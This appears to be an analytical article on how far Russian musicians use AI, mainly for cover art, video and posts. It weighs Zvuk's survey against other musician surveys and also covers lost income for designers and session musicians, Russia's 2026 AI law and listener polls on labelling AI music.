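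Praxia Insights, the research company that ran the survey, recruited a non-random sample through LinkedIn and Facebook groups and two online panels, and paid each person $5. It did not tell them who the client was, which should have reduced any urge to please Berklee or Adobe. According to Berklee's *In Sync* (2026), Adobe, which sells video and design software, supported the study but did not control the recruitment or the analysis.

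The Berklee results may conflict with Zvuk's partly because Berklee's list of uses has five items for music-making but only one for visuals and none for posts, so it would miss musicians who use AI only to write posts. The other likely cause is that Zvuk surveyed people in a mix of jobs, while the Berklee figures cover only musicians. If musicians in Russia resemble those in the Berklee survey, promotional use may lead in Zvuk's results partly because some respondents work only in promotion.

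Musicians may also be more willing to use AI for covers because an AI cover threatens their own craft less than an AI vocal does. A 2026 survey by Uppbeat, which supplies music and other material to video creators, offers some support. Hypebot's *Where Artists Draw the Line on AI* (2026) reports that musicians used AI for jobs such as scheduling promotion, drafting emails and editing clips, but kept songwriting, vocals and direct contact with fans for themselves. Interspace Music's *Uppbeat Creator Report 2026* (2026) reports that only 6.7% of the 1,792 creative professionals surveyed found fully AI-generated content acceptable, though nearly 60% were willing to use AI tools in their work. Designers, by contrast, might not want to hand cover art over to AI.

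This reason probably matters most for song generators. The Berklee musicians used AI for mixing and stem separation at least as readily as for cover art, so evidently many of them don't see every step of making a recording as part of their craft.

The weakest explanation is that audiences object less to AI visuals. Piter.tv's *Более 75% слушателей захотели знать о маркировке ИИ музыки* reports a poll of people in large Russian cities in which visuals were the most accepted use of AI in music, but only 48% approved of them. Sostav.ru's *59% опрошенных россиян выступают против использования ИИ в искусстве* (2026) reports a majority against AI in art generally. A musician who mainly wanted to avoid complaints would do better to use AI for noise removal, which hardly anyone would notice.

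### Two artists who use it differently

The singer IOWA uses AI on the music itself. She told Woman.ru in September 2026 that she could sketch a part with her voice and have a program perform it, which was useful for choirs and individual instruments. She liked getting an idea of the result at once, but said everything had to be redone anyway. Москва 24's *Певица IOWA рассказала, что использует ИИ как помощника при создании песен* (2026) had reported in August that AI also sped up her arranging and helped her choose instruments.

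IOWA uses AI to make a draft that a skilled person then replaces. This takes more effort than choosing one of four covers, and it only works for someone who can hear what is wrong with the draft. She would count towards Zvuk's 85%, and probably towards its 61% if she worked this way on most songs. She would count as a promotional user only if she also made covers or posts with AI.

Filatov & Karas, the duo who made "Spoiler" with Sber's models in 2023, deliberately used no AI on "Включи музыку" ("Turn On the Music") and said so when they released it. In June 2026 they told the Russian music channel Muz-TV that this applied only to that track. They still used AI to look at variations and make material to sample, but not to write whole tracks from a prompt. They said they were now in effect sampling themselves, where they had once had to "plunder" vinyl records and cut up other people's work.

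Filatov & Karas could truthfully have called themselves regular AI users on a questionnaire like Zvuk's. Someone might think they opposed AI from the announcement for "Turn On the Music" alone, or that they made all their music with AI from "Spoiler" alone.

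## How does the result compare with other surveys of musicians?

Zvuk's figures are high compared with those of nine other surveys of musicians or creative workers. Only one of the nine found a larger share of people who had ever used AI than Zvuk's 85%, and none found regular use as high as Zvuk's 61%. But the share who had ever used AI ranged from 34% to 87% across the nine, and much of that variation comes from differences in who was surveyed and how.

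### Who asked, and whom

Four of the surveys come from companies that sell music software. For *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025), LANDR surveyed 1,241 people from its own community between 30 September and 6 October 2025. According to Hypebot's *New survey reveals how 87% of artists really use AI* (2025), 43% of them called themselves advanced music makers. LANDR launched an AI mastering tool twelve years ago, so many of its customers probably came to it for AI.

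Moises and Water & Music collected their 1,525 answers in November and December 2025. Muse Group's *Real musicians on AI in music* (March 2026) covers about 1,200 users of the company's products, which include the guitar site Ultimate Guitar, the notation program MuseScore and the audio editor Audacity. Most of these are not AI products, although some have AI features.

Sonarworks and *Sound On Sound* published their results in February 2026 but collected the answers the previous autumn. In its open invitation, *Sonarworks & SOS AI Survey*, the magazine promised to contact the winners of a prize draw on 15 November 2025. First prize was a pair of headphones, and third prize was Sonarworks' AI vocalist. Inglis is confident that the results are representative because over 70% of respondents were professionals with more than a decade's experience, but this doesn't show that they were typical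 of experienced people.

Rights societies can write to all their members, including those with no interest in AI. The consultancy Goldmedia (2024) surveyed members of APRA AMCOS, the society for Australia and New Zealand. It had asked members of GEMA in Germany and SACEM in France much the same questions for an earlier study, *AI and Music*. AI tools have changed so much since 2023 and 2024 that both studies are mainly of historical interest. Teosto's *AI in the music industry 2025* (2025), from Finland, and SGAE's *Estudio sobre el impacto económico y social de la IA* (2025), from Spain, are more recent, and the two societies collected their answers at almost the same time.

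The only other Russian survey, by MTS AI, included too few musicians to be of much use for comparison. Of its 568 respondents, just 13 worked in music, compared with 155 in design, 135 in art, and 78 in advertising and PR. If those 13 resembled the rest, five or six used AI regularly. The survey probably dates from early 2025, since respondents mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became widely known that January.

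| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Recruitment | What the question covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zvuk | April 2026 | 1,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Muse Group | Published March 2026 | About 1,200 | Users of its products | AI features in music tools, past 3 months |
| Moises and Water & Music | Nov–Dec 2025 | 1,525 | About 80% through Moises | Music-related work, past 12 months |
| Sonarworks | Autumn 2025 | 1,194 | Open invitation, prize draw | Current relationship with AI tools |
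| LANDR | 30 Sept–6 Oct 2025 | 1,241 | Its own community | AI anywhere in the workflow |
| MTS AI | Probably early 2025 | 568, of whom 13 in music | Partly its own clients | Use of neural networks |
| Teosto | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | 1,108 | E-mail to all members, partner organisations, social media | Any music-related use |
| SGAE | 3 Dec 2024–3 Jan 2025 | 1,257 | E-mail to members | AI tools in work with music |
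| Goldmedia for APRA AMCOS (history) | 31 May–20 June 2024 | 4,274 | Members | Work with music and creation in general |
| Goldmedia for GEMA and SACEM (history) | 30 Oct–20 Nov 2023 | 15,073 | Members | Work with music and creation in general |

The next table gives the results as shares of all respondents, with several recalculated from the published figures. A dash marks an unknown figure.

| Survey | Have used AI | Regular use | Leading task |
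|---|---|---|---|
| Zvuk | 85% | 61% | Cover art, video and posts |
| Muse Group | About 53% (published as 70%) | – | Noise removal, 28% |
| Moises and Water & Music | 67% | – | Stem separation, 47% |
| Sonarworks | About 70% | 21% | Audio restoration, 58% |
| LANDR | 87% | – | – |
| MTS AI | 74% | 43% | – |
| Teosto | 47% | About 7%, in making music | Composition and lyrics, 21% |
| SGAE | 34% | About 8%, in composing | Production, 18% |
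| Goldmedia for APRA AMCOS (history) | 38% | About 13% | Production, 17% |
| Goldmedia for GEMA and SACEM (history) | 35% | About 4%, in creative work | Production, 15% |

### Percentages of whom?

Some well-known figures from these surveys apply to only part of the sample. Moises and Water & Music report that 71% had used AI for stem separation and 24% had generated full songs, but they asked only the 1,021 people who had used AI in the past year. Among all 1,525 respondents, the shares are about 47% and 16%.

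Something similar happened in Australia and New Zealand. Goldmedia's *AI and Music* (2024), a summary of the main findings, states that 33% already use AI regularly in their work, next to the 38% of all members who have ever used it. In the full study, the 33% is a share of the 1,618 AI users, of whom 5% used it always or almost always and 28% quite often. About 13% of all the members surveyed were therefore regular users, but a reader of the summary could easily conclude that nearly everyone who tries AI keeps using it.

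Muse Group's 70% is evidently a share of only the 937 people who were at least somewhat familiar with AI features in music tools, out of about 1,240 surveyed. Its percentages for people aged 18 to 24 fit a group of 199, of whom 147 were at least somewhat familiar with these features. The reported share of that age group who had recently used one, 45.58%, is 67 out of those 147. The other age groups all show the same pattern. The 653 people who had used an AI feature make up 70% of the 937, but only 53% of everyone surveyed. Some of the others may have used AI without knowing it, so 53% is a minimum.

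These examples make it a little more likely that Zvuk's 61% is also a share of AI users. If so, about 52% of all its respondents used AI regularly.

People also make mistakes when they repeat survey results. Owsinski gives 48% for AI mixing assistance in the Sonarworks survey, but Sonarworks' own chart shows 38%. Owsinski also reports that 68% of respondents worked in jazz and blues and hardly any in electronic music. According to Inglis, 38% worked in electronic music, and jazz and blues were among the genres that respondents thought would be hardest for AI to imitate. Owsinski seems to have read the wrong chart, and so worried needlessly that the survey had missed electronic producers.

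### Why the results differ

Survey dates explain part of the spread. The best evidence comes from Finland, where Teosto ran two surveys about fifteen months apart. Teosto's *A third of music authors are already using AI* (2023) put use at about a third in autumn 2023, and the later survey put it at 47%, about 14 points higher. Teosto's *Tekoäly musiikissa* (2023) gives 21% for AI in the process of making music, and that figure also rose 14 points, to 35%, by the later survey. At that pace, Teosto would have found that about 61% had ever used AI by April 2026. The date could therefore account for 14 of the 38 points between Teosto's 47% and Zvuk's result.

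This estimate is rough because the later Finnish survey also reached people through partner organisations and social media, which may account for some of the rise. Still, the rise is probably real. TONO's *The year that became a KI crossroads* (2026) reports that more members of the Norwegian rights society used AI to make music in 2025, even as scepticism grew.

Spain and Finland differ by 13 points in the same month, and age explains only about three of them. Teosto's respondents were younger, with 42% under 45, compared with 21% of SGAE's. But use in Finland was fairly even up to the age of 54, at 51% to 55%, and fell to 35% among older people. If the Finnish sample had the Spanish ages, its result would only drop to about 44%. The other ten points must come from other differences, such as the countries, the kinds of members or the wording of the questions. So two rights societies can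 differ by almost as much as one society changes in a year.

The time window matters less, and it can't explain why the rights societies found lower use than Moises and Muse Group. The societies asked whether members had ever used AI, while Moises asked about the past twelve months and Muse Group about the past three, which should have lowered the two companies' results. Goldmedia found that 15% of AI users in the APRA AMCOS survey had tried it only once. If all those attempts had been more than a year old, a twelve-month window would have reduced that survey's figure from 38% to about 32%. The same proportional reduction would take Zvuk's 85% to about 72%, quite close to the results of Moises and Sonarworks.

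#### What counts as AI

The definition of AI use can make a much bigger difference. Teosto's 47% falls to 35% if we count only making music, because 12% of respondents had used AI only for other things, such as marketing or cover art. LANDR's 87% falls to 29% if we count only song generators. In Finland, just 6% had used AI to create a complete song.

General chatbots also affect the comparison. Among AI users in SGAE's Spanish survey, 67% had used ChatGPT, 42% Suno, 36% the mastering program Ozone and 29% the image generator DALL-E. A songwriter who uses ChatGPT only to draft emails to venues might not think of it when a company asks about AI features in music software.

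People also differ in what they call AI. When Muse Group asked what "AI features" meant, 40% thought first of generating new material and 32% of help with technical tasks. People in the first group might not count noise removal as AI.

There is a hint of this in the Moises survey. About 80% of respondents came through Moises, but only 67% of the whole sample said they had used AI for music-related work in the past year. Even if nobody recruited through Water & Music said yes, at most 84% of the Moises recruits did, so at least 16% said no or weren't sure. Some may have followed Moises without using the app, or felt that practising guitar at home wasn't "work". But others probably used its AI regularly and didn't recognise it as AI.

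Comparing LANDR with Moises gives a rough idea of how much the questions affect the results. Both mainly surveyed people connected with an AI music company, only weeks apart, but LANDR's result was 87% and Moises's was 67%. LANDR gave respondents a list of 52 uses, while Moises and Water & Music started with one general question. The long list may well have produced much of the 20-point gap, though the two companies' different customers may also explain some of it.

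#### Professionals and customers

Professional musicians use AI more than hobbyists in both surveys that allow a comparison. The gap was 18 points in the Moises survey, and wider in Muse Group's when people unfamiliar with AI features are included. About 60% of Muse Group's professionals had used an AI feature in the past three months, compared with 29% of beginners. Only 98 of Muse Group's respondents were professionals, so their figure could easily be off by ten points, but the gap is still clear.

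Zvuk surveyed members of the industry, presumably including few hobbyists, which should have raised its result. In the Moises survey, the rate among professionals was 11 percentage points higher than the overall rate. But people who earn a living from music aren't always keener on AI. Among Finns who weren't using it, 80% of those who lived mainly from music were unlikely to use it in their own music or had ruled it out, compared with 74% of those who earned a side income from music.

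It is hard to test whether the customers of AI companies use AI more than other musicians. If the Finnish figure had kept rising at its earlier pace, it would have reached about 56% in November 2025. That is 11 points below the Moises figure and 31 below LANDR's, but slightly above the corrected figure for Muse Group. The *Sound On Sound* survey reached 70% without recruiting from an AI company's customer list, probably because producers and engineers have had AI in their software for some time. So a company survey doesn't always produce a high figure. The result seems to depend more on what the company sells and what its customers do for a living.

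Together, a later date and a professional sample could raise a result like Finland's 47% to roughly 72%. A long list of uses, a friendly group of respondents or real differences between Russia and Finland could explain the remaining 13 points between that and Zvuk's 85%. This estimate is crude, since the effects overlap and nobody has measured them in Russia, but it is at least plausible that 85% have ever used AI.

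### Is 61% regular use believable?

Zvuk's figure for regular use is more surprising. It is 18 points above MTS AI's 43%, almost three times Sonarworks' figure and nearly five times APRA AMCOS's. The other rights societies asked narrower questions. Of the 382 Finns who used AI to make music, only 20% used it "quite" or "very" much, which is about 7% of all respondents. In Spain, 99 respondents, or about 8%, regularly used AI for composing.

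Regular users also made up an unusually large share of the people in Zvuk's survey who had ever used AI: about 72%, compared with 58% in the MTS AI survey, 33% in the APRA AMCOS survey and 30% in the Sonarworks survey. The two Russian surveys may have the highest shares for reasons that have little to do with Russia. Respondents to the MTS AI survey who used AI could only choose between "regularly" and "rarely", with no option in between. Many of them also worked in design or advertising, which constantly need new pictures and text.

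The Spanish survey suggests that how often musicians use AI depends on the task. SGAE found that 48% of the people who used AI for marketing, artwork, social media or administration did so often or almost always, while 24% of AI users composed with it that often. This is plausible, because musicians have to announce every concert but may only occasionally need help with a melody. If Zvuk's respondents mostly used AI for promotion, they would use it more often than people who use it to compose.

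However, even 48% is well short of 72%, and the Spanish marketing figure comes from only 146 people. The sixteen months between the two surveys could explain some of the remaining gap, because AI tools improved a great deal in that time.

Zvuk's 61% for regular AI use is close to Muse Group's result that roughly 60% of professionals had used an AI feature in a music tool at least once in the past three months. Muse Group's figure includes one-time users, so 61% would be an implausibly high rate of regular use if Zvuk had asked only about music tools. It is easier to believe if chatbots and image generators also counted, as the uses Zvuk reported suggest they did.

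### Do musicians differ, or only the lists?

Zvuk's respondents put promotion first, while people in the Moises survey put stem separation first. The simplest explanation is that Moises' respondents couldn't choose promotion. Moises and Water & Music asked which "music-specific tasks" people had used AI for and offered 17 options. None of the ten most popular was promotional, and the phrase "music-specific" seems to exclude cover art and social media posts. In a separate question about what AI had helped them achieve, 19% of AI users said they had created content for social media or promotion, which put it ninth, just behind saving money on studios or session musicians.

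The ten uses in Muse Group's results don't include promotion either, nor do the tool categories that Sonarworks lists. LANDR did include it. Its respondents most wanted AI to help them make cover art, research audiences and plan promotion, and over 80% either used AI for these tasks or wanted to. This is the closest support for Zvuk's ranking, although it combines people who make covers with AI and people who would like to.

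A list can also distort the answers people give about music. Muse Group's *Do Musicians Really Hate AI?* says in its full title that 82% don't want AI generating their music. Respondents had to choose the one place where they would most like AI in their work, and 18% chose generating material they could guide and edit. The other 82% chose something else, such as technical cleanup, or weren't sure. When Muse Group asked separately about generative AI, 67% were open to it.

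But the musicians also differ. Among AI users, 71% in the Moises survey had used stem separation, compared with 38% in Muse Group's, although both surveys listed it. Moises' best-known product separates stems, while Muse Group owns Audacity, which people use to edit and clean up recordings. Noise removal was the most common use among Muse Group's AI users, at 54%. Each company largely found that its customers use AI for the kind of work its products do. A streaming service that deals with artists and labels when they release music might well likewise hear most about covers and posts.

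The rights society surveys are the best test because their lists included both music and promotion. Promotion did not come first in any of them:

| Survey | Music production | Composing and other creative work | Promotion and related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldmedia for APRA AMCOS | 17% | 14% | 16% |
| SGAE | 18% | 17% | 12% |
| Goldmedia for GEMA and SACEM | 15% | 11% | 11% |

Promotional use came very close to production in Australia and New Zealand. Another 6% of respondents there had used AI for music videos, which Goldmedia counted separately. If at least one in six of them had not also ticked marketing and artwork, including them would have brought promotional use level with production or above it. But the marketing category also included administration and distribution, which aren't promotion in the narrow sense. Teosto found a wider gap, with 35% having used AI in making music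 and 27% in other music-related work. In the Berklee survey, which also offered both kinds of use, cover art came last.

The lists explain why promotion is missing from the Moises results, but not why it came first in Zvuk's. The most likely reason it came first is the mix of jobs among respondents. Of Teosto's 1,108 respondents, 1,018 wrote music or lyrics and only 74 represented a record label, while Zvuk's sample may have been much more mixed.

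A small share of non-musicians in a survey could change which use of AI ranks first. Suppose the musicians matched Teosto's respondents, with 35% using AI to make music and 27% for other tasks, while 60% of the managers, marketers and label staff used it for promotion and 5% for music. Promotion would then rank first if the non-musicians made up about 13% of the sample or more. The 60% and 5% are guesses, but the point doesn't depend on them. Zvuk's ranking could be correct for its respondents even if the musicians among them mostly used AI for music.

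## Does AI use take paid work away from people in music?

AI probably takes paid work away from some designers, video makers and session musicians, and saves money for the people who would have hired them. Nobody has measured either effect in Russia. Zvuk's survey can't settle the question because it counted how many people use AI, not how much work they would otherwise have paid for.

Anya, the invented singer, might once have paid a designer 5,000 rubles for a cover. If she now uses AI instead, the designer loses that work. But if she used to crop a photo from her phone or ask a friend for a favour, nobody loses any pay. She might also have made nothing without AI. That is rare for covers, because distributors require them, but probably common for video, since few singers with a small following would have paid someone to make ten vertical clips.

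### Working out the loss

Someone with the right data could calculate what designers lose on covers:

income lost = releases × share with an AI cover × share of those that would otherwise have paid × usual fee

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that musicians put out 100,000 releases in a year and half of them have cover art made with AI. If 20% of those 50,000 releases would otherwise have had a paid cover, at 5,000 rubles each, AI would have replaced 10,000 paid jobs and designers would have lost 50 million rubles.

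Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the loss, but three of them are fairly easy to find out. Distributors know how many releases they deliver, designers advertise their prices, and a survey can ask how many releases had AI covers. Zvuk's 61% wouldn't do for this, since it is a share of people and includes every kind of AI use. The share that would otherwise have paid is much harder to pin down, because it concerns something that didn't happen. With the other three numbers unchanged, it moves the result a long way:

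| Share that would otherwise have paid | Paid covers lost | Income lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 5 million rubles |
| 20% | 10,000 | 50 million rubles |
| 60% | 30,000 | 150 million rubles |

A survey could help estimate how many AI covers replace paid work by asking the people who make them how they got their last cover before using AI. This would be better than guessing, though newcomers would have no earlier cover to report, and someone who paid a designer in 2022 might have stopped anyway for lack of money.

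Designers' losses also depend on who uses AI. Suppose independent artists put out 90,000 of the releases, and would otherwise have paid a designer 3,000 rubles each for 5% of their AI covers. Labels put out the other 10,000, and would have paid 20,000 rubles each for 80% of theirs. If both groups use AI for half their covers, designers lose about 7 million rubles from the independents and 80 million from the labels. The labels account for more than nine tenths of the loss with only a tenth of the releases. So a survey that finds a few dozen label managers making covers with AI could indicate a larger loss for designers than one that finds thousands of singers doing so.

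The formula leaves out falling prices. If designers still sell 15,000 covers a year but have to charge 4,000 rubles instead of 5,000 because their clients could use AI, they lose another 15 million rubles a year. On the other hand, an AI cover isn't always a lost job, since a designer may have made it and charged for it.

The same goes for video. Cream Soda, a Russian dance group, released an AI video for "Melancholia" in April 2021, and it had about 2.2 million views by 2024. According to Budnik and colleagues, two media artists made it from a third person's idea. The researchers also made their own AI video for Jennie Moz-Art's "Melody of Your Soul", which already had a video, and counted 2.7 million views of an AI video for Deep Purple's 1970 song "Child in Time". It seems unlikely that a video maker lost an order because of either of these last two videos.

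### Forecasts of lost income

The largest Russian estimate comes from HSE University in Moscow. In October 2025 its researchers presented what they called the first Russian study of generative AI's economic impact on creative professions. They chose the 12 professions they considered most vulnerable, then estimated how much of the content in each would be AI-generated and how far the incomes of people who don't use AI would fall. *HSE Researchers Assess Creative Industry Losses from Use of GenAI* reports that the total loss of income could reach 1 trillion rubles by 2030.

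Most of the expected trillion-ruble loss is outside music. Russian music streaming earned about 46 billion rubles in 2025, less than a twentieth of that amount. The researchers expected programmers and people in advertising and marketing to lose the most. It is unclear whether the trillion rubles would be lost in one year or over several.

The figure is higher than a net loss would be because the researchers deliberately left out gains such as higher productivity and looked at "traditional" creators who don't use neural networks. If Zvuk's figures are right, such people are a minority in music. A composer who uses AI can still lose commissions to it, but she may also finish the remaining ones faster.

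HSE University expects AI "penetration" above 25% for composers, writers, translators and journalists. This seems to mean AI's share of the work produced, which isn't the same as its share of the money. If AI supplies a quarter of all background music, but mostly for home videos that would have used a free track, composers lose very little. Estimating their losses again requires knowing how much of the AI music replaced music someone would have paid for, and that figure is missing.

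A global forecast gives a similar percentage. The consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that AI could put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, or €4 billion a year, Complete Music Update reported. "Music creators" here means songwriters, so losses to performers and labels would be additional. CISAC, the international body for rights societies, commissioned the study and presented it as a call for lawmakers to act urgently, so it has as much interest in a high figure for losses as Zvuk has in a high figure for use.

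РБК's *Пермские музыкальные лейблы могут терять до 10 млн руб. в год* (2026) gives the smallest estimate: music labels in Perm, a city of about a million people near the Urals, could lose up to 10 million rubles a year because of neural networks. Experts also forecast total losses for the industry of about 20% of revenue. If both figures describe the same labels, their combined revenue is around 50 million rubles a year, or roughly $600,000, which is believable for a regional scene. But the 10 million could also be a maximum for one label, and the 20% could be for the whole country. The method behind either figure is unknown. Labels usually pay for covers and videos, so using AI for promotion would save them money. The forecast therefore makes more sense as a warning about competition from generated songs.

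### The proposal to ban earning from AI works

In December 2024 the National Federation of the Music Industry, whose members include the labels Black Star and Lotus Music, estimated that musicians would lose 3.5 billion rubles a year to "neural covers", cover versions in which AI imitates a famous singer's voice. Readers of Zvuk's survey could easily mistake these for cover pictures.

A neural cover can cost other musicians money because streaming services generally put much of their revenue into a common pool and divide it according to streams. To cost musicians 3.5 billion rubles in this way, neural covers would have needed more than 9% of the roughly 37 billion that Russian streaming earned in 2024, and an even larger share of the pool, since services keep part of the revenue. That seems too high, given that fully AI-generated tracks of every kind made up only 1–3% of streams on the French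 service Deezer in 2026, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The Federation may have counted other losses too, or expected neural covers to grow quickly.

Some imitations also help the person they imitate. The French producer Lnkhey used a cloned voice of the singer Angèle in a remix that got millions of plays, and she then performed that version in concert. The track "Heart on My Sleeve", which imitated Drake and The Weeknd, got over a million streams in 2023 but was withdrawn for copyright infringement.

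The Federation wanted works generated by neural networks to have no copyright protection and earn no money. Its chief executive, Nikita Danilov, argued that the law already protected only the results of human creative work. According to www1.ru's *Russian music industry demands ban on monetization of AI-generated content*, Yandex and other technology companies replied that AI is a tool, and that a person who uses it to carry out a creative idea should keep the copyright. The two positions are closer than they look in easy cases, since few people would deny IOWA the rights to a song she wrote just because she sketched its choir part with AI. A song that someone ordered from a generator in one sentence is a harder case, and a ban would have needed a rule for distinguishing it from a song like IOWA's.

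No such ban has become law. While Russia's general AI law was still a draft, the Federation joined book publishers and animation companies in warning Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko that fully AI-generated works might get the same legal status as human ones, according to the Association of Animation Film's *Media Industry Raises Concerns Over Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence*. A presidential council on civil law also criticised the draft, partly because it contradicted the Civil Code. In June 2026, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* reported that lawmakers had removed copyright from the text and left it for later rules.

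The State Duma adopted the law on 8 July 2026. It doesn't decide who owns AI-made works or whether anyone may earn from them, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law therefore contains neither the rule the Federation feared nor the ban it wanted. It does require anyone who offers a large AI model to tell users who owns the rights to the results, so a singer should be able to find out before a release whether she may use her AI cover commercially.

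The industry did worse on payment for AI training. The day before the vote, artists and labels were still asking to be paid when developers train AI on their works, according to BFM.ru's *Креативная индустрия России недовольна законопроектом о регулировании ИИ* (2026). The law instead lets developers of officially recognised Russian models train on works that they obtained lawfully or that are openly accessible. Denuo assumes they can do so for free. That may change, since amendments proposed by August would make developers compensate rights holders, with the government deciding how, according to BFM.ru's *Разработчиков моделей ИИ могут обязать выплачивать компенсацию правообладателям* (2026). Such payments would go to people who own existing works and would not replace lost commissions, such as the order a designer lost because her client used Kandinsky.

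The argument about earning from AI tracks continues. Kommersant's *Искусственный интеллект вышел на панель* (2026) reported that experts at a Moscow music festival disagreed about it in September 2026. The initiative under discussion in October was milder and would label AI tracks on streaming services. A producer told Prime that labelling could help protect musicians' copyright.

Even a strict ban would probably have done little for designers. Musicians earn money from the song and hardly ever from its cover art, so a singer who released a human recording with AI cover art would have lost no income under the ban.

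### Who says AI has raised their income

The best figures on gains come from the Moises survey, though most of its respondents were Moises users. Moises and Water & Music asked 983 people who earn money from music how AI had affected that income. About 26% said it had gone up, fewer than 4% said it had gone down, and 56% saw no change. The remaining 14% or so may have been unsure.

The survey is fairly good evidence that many musicians who use AI don't feel that it has made them poorer, but much weaker evidence about music as a whole. A backing singer who lost most of her studio work has little reason to follow an AI music company, and may have left the profession before the survey began. People are also poor judges of why their income changed. A guitarist who started using AI in a year when he played more weddings may credit the software for the extra income. The answers also don't show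 amounts, so a gain of $20 counts as much as a loss of half a year's pay.

Some of the bias could run the other way, because the 983 respondents appear to include people who don't use AI. They would mostly report no change, so the share who gained income may be higher among AI users. AI users were more likely to say AI had helped them learn more songs (40%), try new genres (33%) or improve production quality (30%) than earn more.

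Savings on covers can also be smaller than they look. About 21% of the professionals who used AI, and 11% of the hobbyists, paid $50 or more a month for AI tools. At the exchange rate of September 2026, $50 a month is about 50,000 rubles a year, enough for ten covers from a designer who charges 5,000. That subscription may be worthwhile for mixing or stem separation, but a singer who releases four singles a year wouldn't save money by buying it only for covers. This comparison doesn't apply to free tools, and a quarter of the hobbyists used only those.

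### One person's saving, another's lost job

Saving money on studios or session musicians was among the ten most common outcomes in the Moises survey. When a musician saves money by not hiring a session musician, the session musician loses the same amount, but that loss appears in the figures only if they also took the survey. A survey of people who hire musicians will therefore tend to show that AI is good for incomes, even when it only moves money from one person to another.

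The same contrast appears within a single study, *AI in the Music Industry* (2025), by France's public body for music, the Centre national de la musique (CNM), and the consultancy BearingPoint. It lists among AI's benefits the ability to add backing vocals to a finished track without booking studio time or more singers. Later it reports that backing musicians are getting less studio work, a decline that began with digital recording and that AI is now speeding up. Instrument doubling and choir singing are especially exposed. Both statements can be true, since singers lose work when AI vocals make it unnecessary to book them.

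The study predicts that music professions will change more than disappear. This prediction is informed opinion, based on published material and about thirty interviews with professionals, and the study doesn't count lost jobs. It describes the situation in spring 2025, when the CNM found generated music good enough for ambient playlists but below professional standards for other uses. The tools have improved since, so the study may now be too optimistic about the jobs it described as safe.

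The study's reasoning about which jobs are at risk has held up better. The work most at risk is technical work done to a known standard, especially on a small budget. Background music for a television programme is easier to automate than a film score, and an arranger who carries out someone else's idea is easier to replace than one hired for their own ideas. Sound engineers are losing routine jobs such as cleaning up tracks, but the study predicts that they will supervise the software and correct its mistakes. Backing musicians are safest on stage, because audiences want to see people play.

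Independent artists benefit from AI, according to the study. They can make a professional-sounding recording without a label or a studio, and a songwriter who can't sing can generate a convincing demo to send to performers. If the songwriter used to pay a demo singer, that singer loses work. Labels and managers may be able to take on more artists because each one takes less work. If they do, some of the money they save will go back into music, though not necessarily to the people who lost income.

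The CNM considered AI tools for marketing material mature and likely to spread widely, since they can produce a first version of a campaign's visuals in minutes. It also considered AI assistance with music videos mature, but expected fewer people to use it. This would fit a market in which AI takes over simple promotional images first and video makers keep more of their work for longer, although video models have improved a great deal since May 2025.

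The Gaidar Institute, an economic research centre in Moscow, lists designers, marketers and public relations specialists among about 50 professions under pressure from both AI and older kinds of automation. They make covers, plan campaigns and write press texts, which are the uses of AI that Zvuk's respondents named most. The list shows that AI could do part of their work, but not how many of them have lost orders from musicians.

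If the French study's reasoning also applies to cover art, the losses will probably be uneven. A band that hires an illustrator because fans recognise her style will probably keep hiring her. A student who puts titles on stock photographs for 3,000 rubles is much easier to replace, and many designers start with jobs like that.

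## Do listeners accept it, and must musicians disclose it?

Many listeners object to AI music and most want it labelled, though they seem to mind AI visuals less. As of December 2026, Russian law doesn't require musicians to disclose AI use in music or visuals. Yandex Music requires disclosure, but only of AI used on the track itself.

### What listeners tell pollsters

In July 2026 the music marketing agency (Uni)verse polled residents of Moscow, St Petersburg and other Russian cities with more than a million people. Piter.tv reported that 48% approved of using AI for visual content, the most accepted use, and about a third approved of using it to generate music. More than 75% wanted labels on tracks made wholly by AI, but 43% saw no problem with AI music if it was well made and sounded good. The number of respondents is unknown. The agency promotes musicians, so it has some interest in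 finding that fans accept AI visuals.

Respondents seemed much less favourable to AI in a poll that the streaming service KION Music and the technology site Hi-Tech Mail published in November 2026. According to Sostav.ru, 59% thought that people in creative professions shouldn't use AI in their work, and 60% thought AI lowered society's cultural level. Only 25% accepted AI in music, and 93% wanted AI content marked in some way. The respondents were Russians, but it is not known how many there were or how the two companies found them.

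The two polls got similar results, though they asked different questions. KION Music and Hi-Tech Mail asked whether artists should use AI, which is a question of principle. In that poll 59% opposed AI in art, so up to 41% didn't. (Uni)verse asked about AI music that sounds good, so respondents could imagine a song they liked, and 43% didn't mind it.

Some people accept AI and still want labels. Among the KION respondents, 93% wanted labels and 59% opposed AI in art, so at least 34% wanted labels without opposing it. By the same reasoning, at least 18% of the (Uni)verse respondents wanted labels on wholly AI-made tracks and didn't mind good AI music.

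The KION announcement, carried by CNews, attributes the demand for labels to the difficulty of recognising AI music. 28% of respondents claimed they could always tell it apart, 46% could only some of the time and 26% noticed no difference. But difficulty can't be the only reason, because at least 21% of respondents must have claimed they could always tell and still wanted labels. Some people may think that artists should be open about using AI.

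The poll results on images also seem to conflict. Visual content came first in the (Uni)verse poll, but only 18% of the KION respondents accepted AI in fine art, fewer than accepted it in music. This is probably because people don't think of a single's cover as fine art. The (Uni)verse result is therefore the better guide to promotional use, though fewer than half of that poll's respondents approved of AI in visual content.

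#### The same questions outside Russia

A larger poll by Deezer and the research company Ipsos covered 9,000 people in eight countries, including 1,000 in Germany. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Deezer-Studie* that 79% of the German respondents wanted clear labels on wholly AI-made music. This is close to the (Uni)verse result on nearly the same question. The KION figure of 93% is probably higher because marking AI content "in some way" is vaguer and easier to agree with.

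| Poll | Respondents | Wanted labels | Accepted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Uni)verse, July 2026 | Residents of large Russian cities, number unknown | Over 75%, on wholly AI-made tracks | 48% for visuals, about a third for generating music |
| KION Music and Hi-Tech Mail, November 2026 | Russians, number unknown | 93%, on AI content in general | 25% in music |
| Deezer and Ipsos, November 2026 | 9,000 in eight countries | 79% of Germans, on wholly AI-made music | 43% of Germans for production work such as mixing |

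Among the Germans, 54% found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to release a complete song made with little human involvement, and 57% objected to an artist using a voice that wasn't their own. Fewer people seem to object to assistive tools, but AI mixing and mastering still didn't have majority support.

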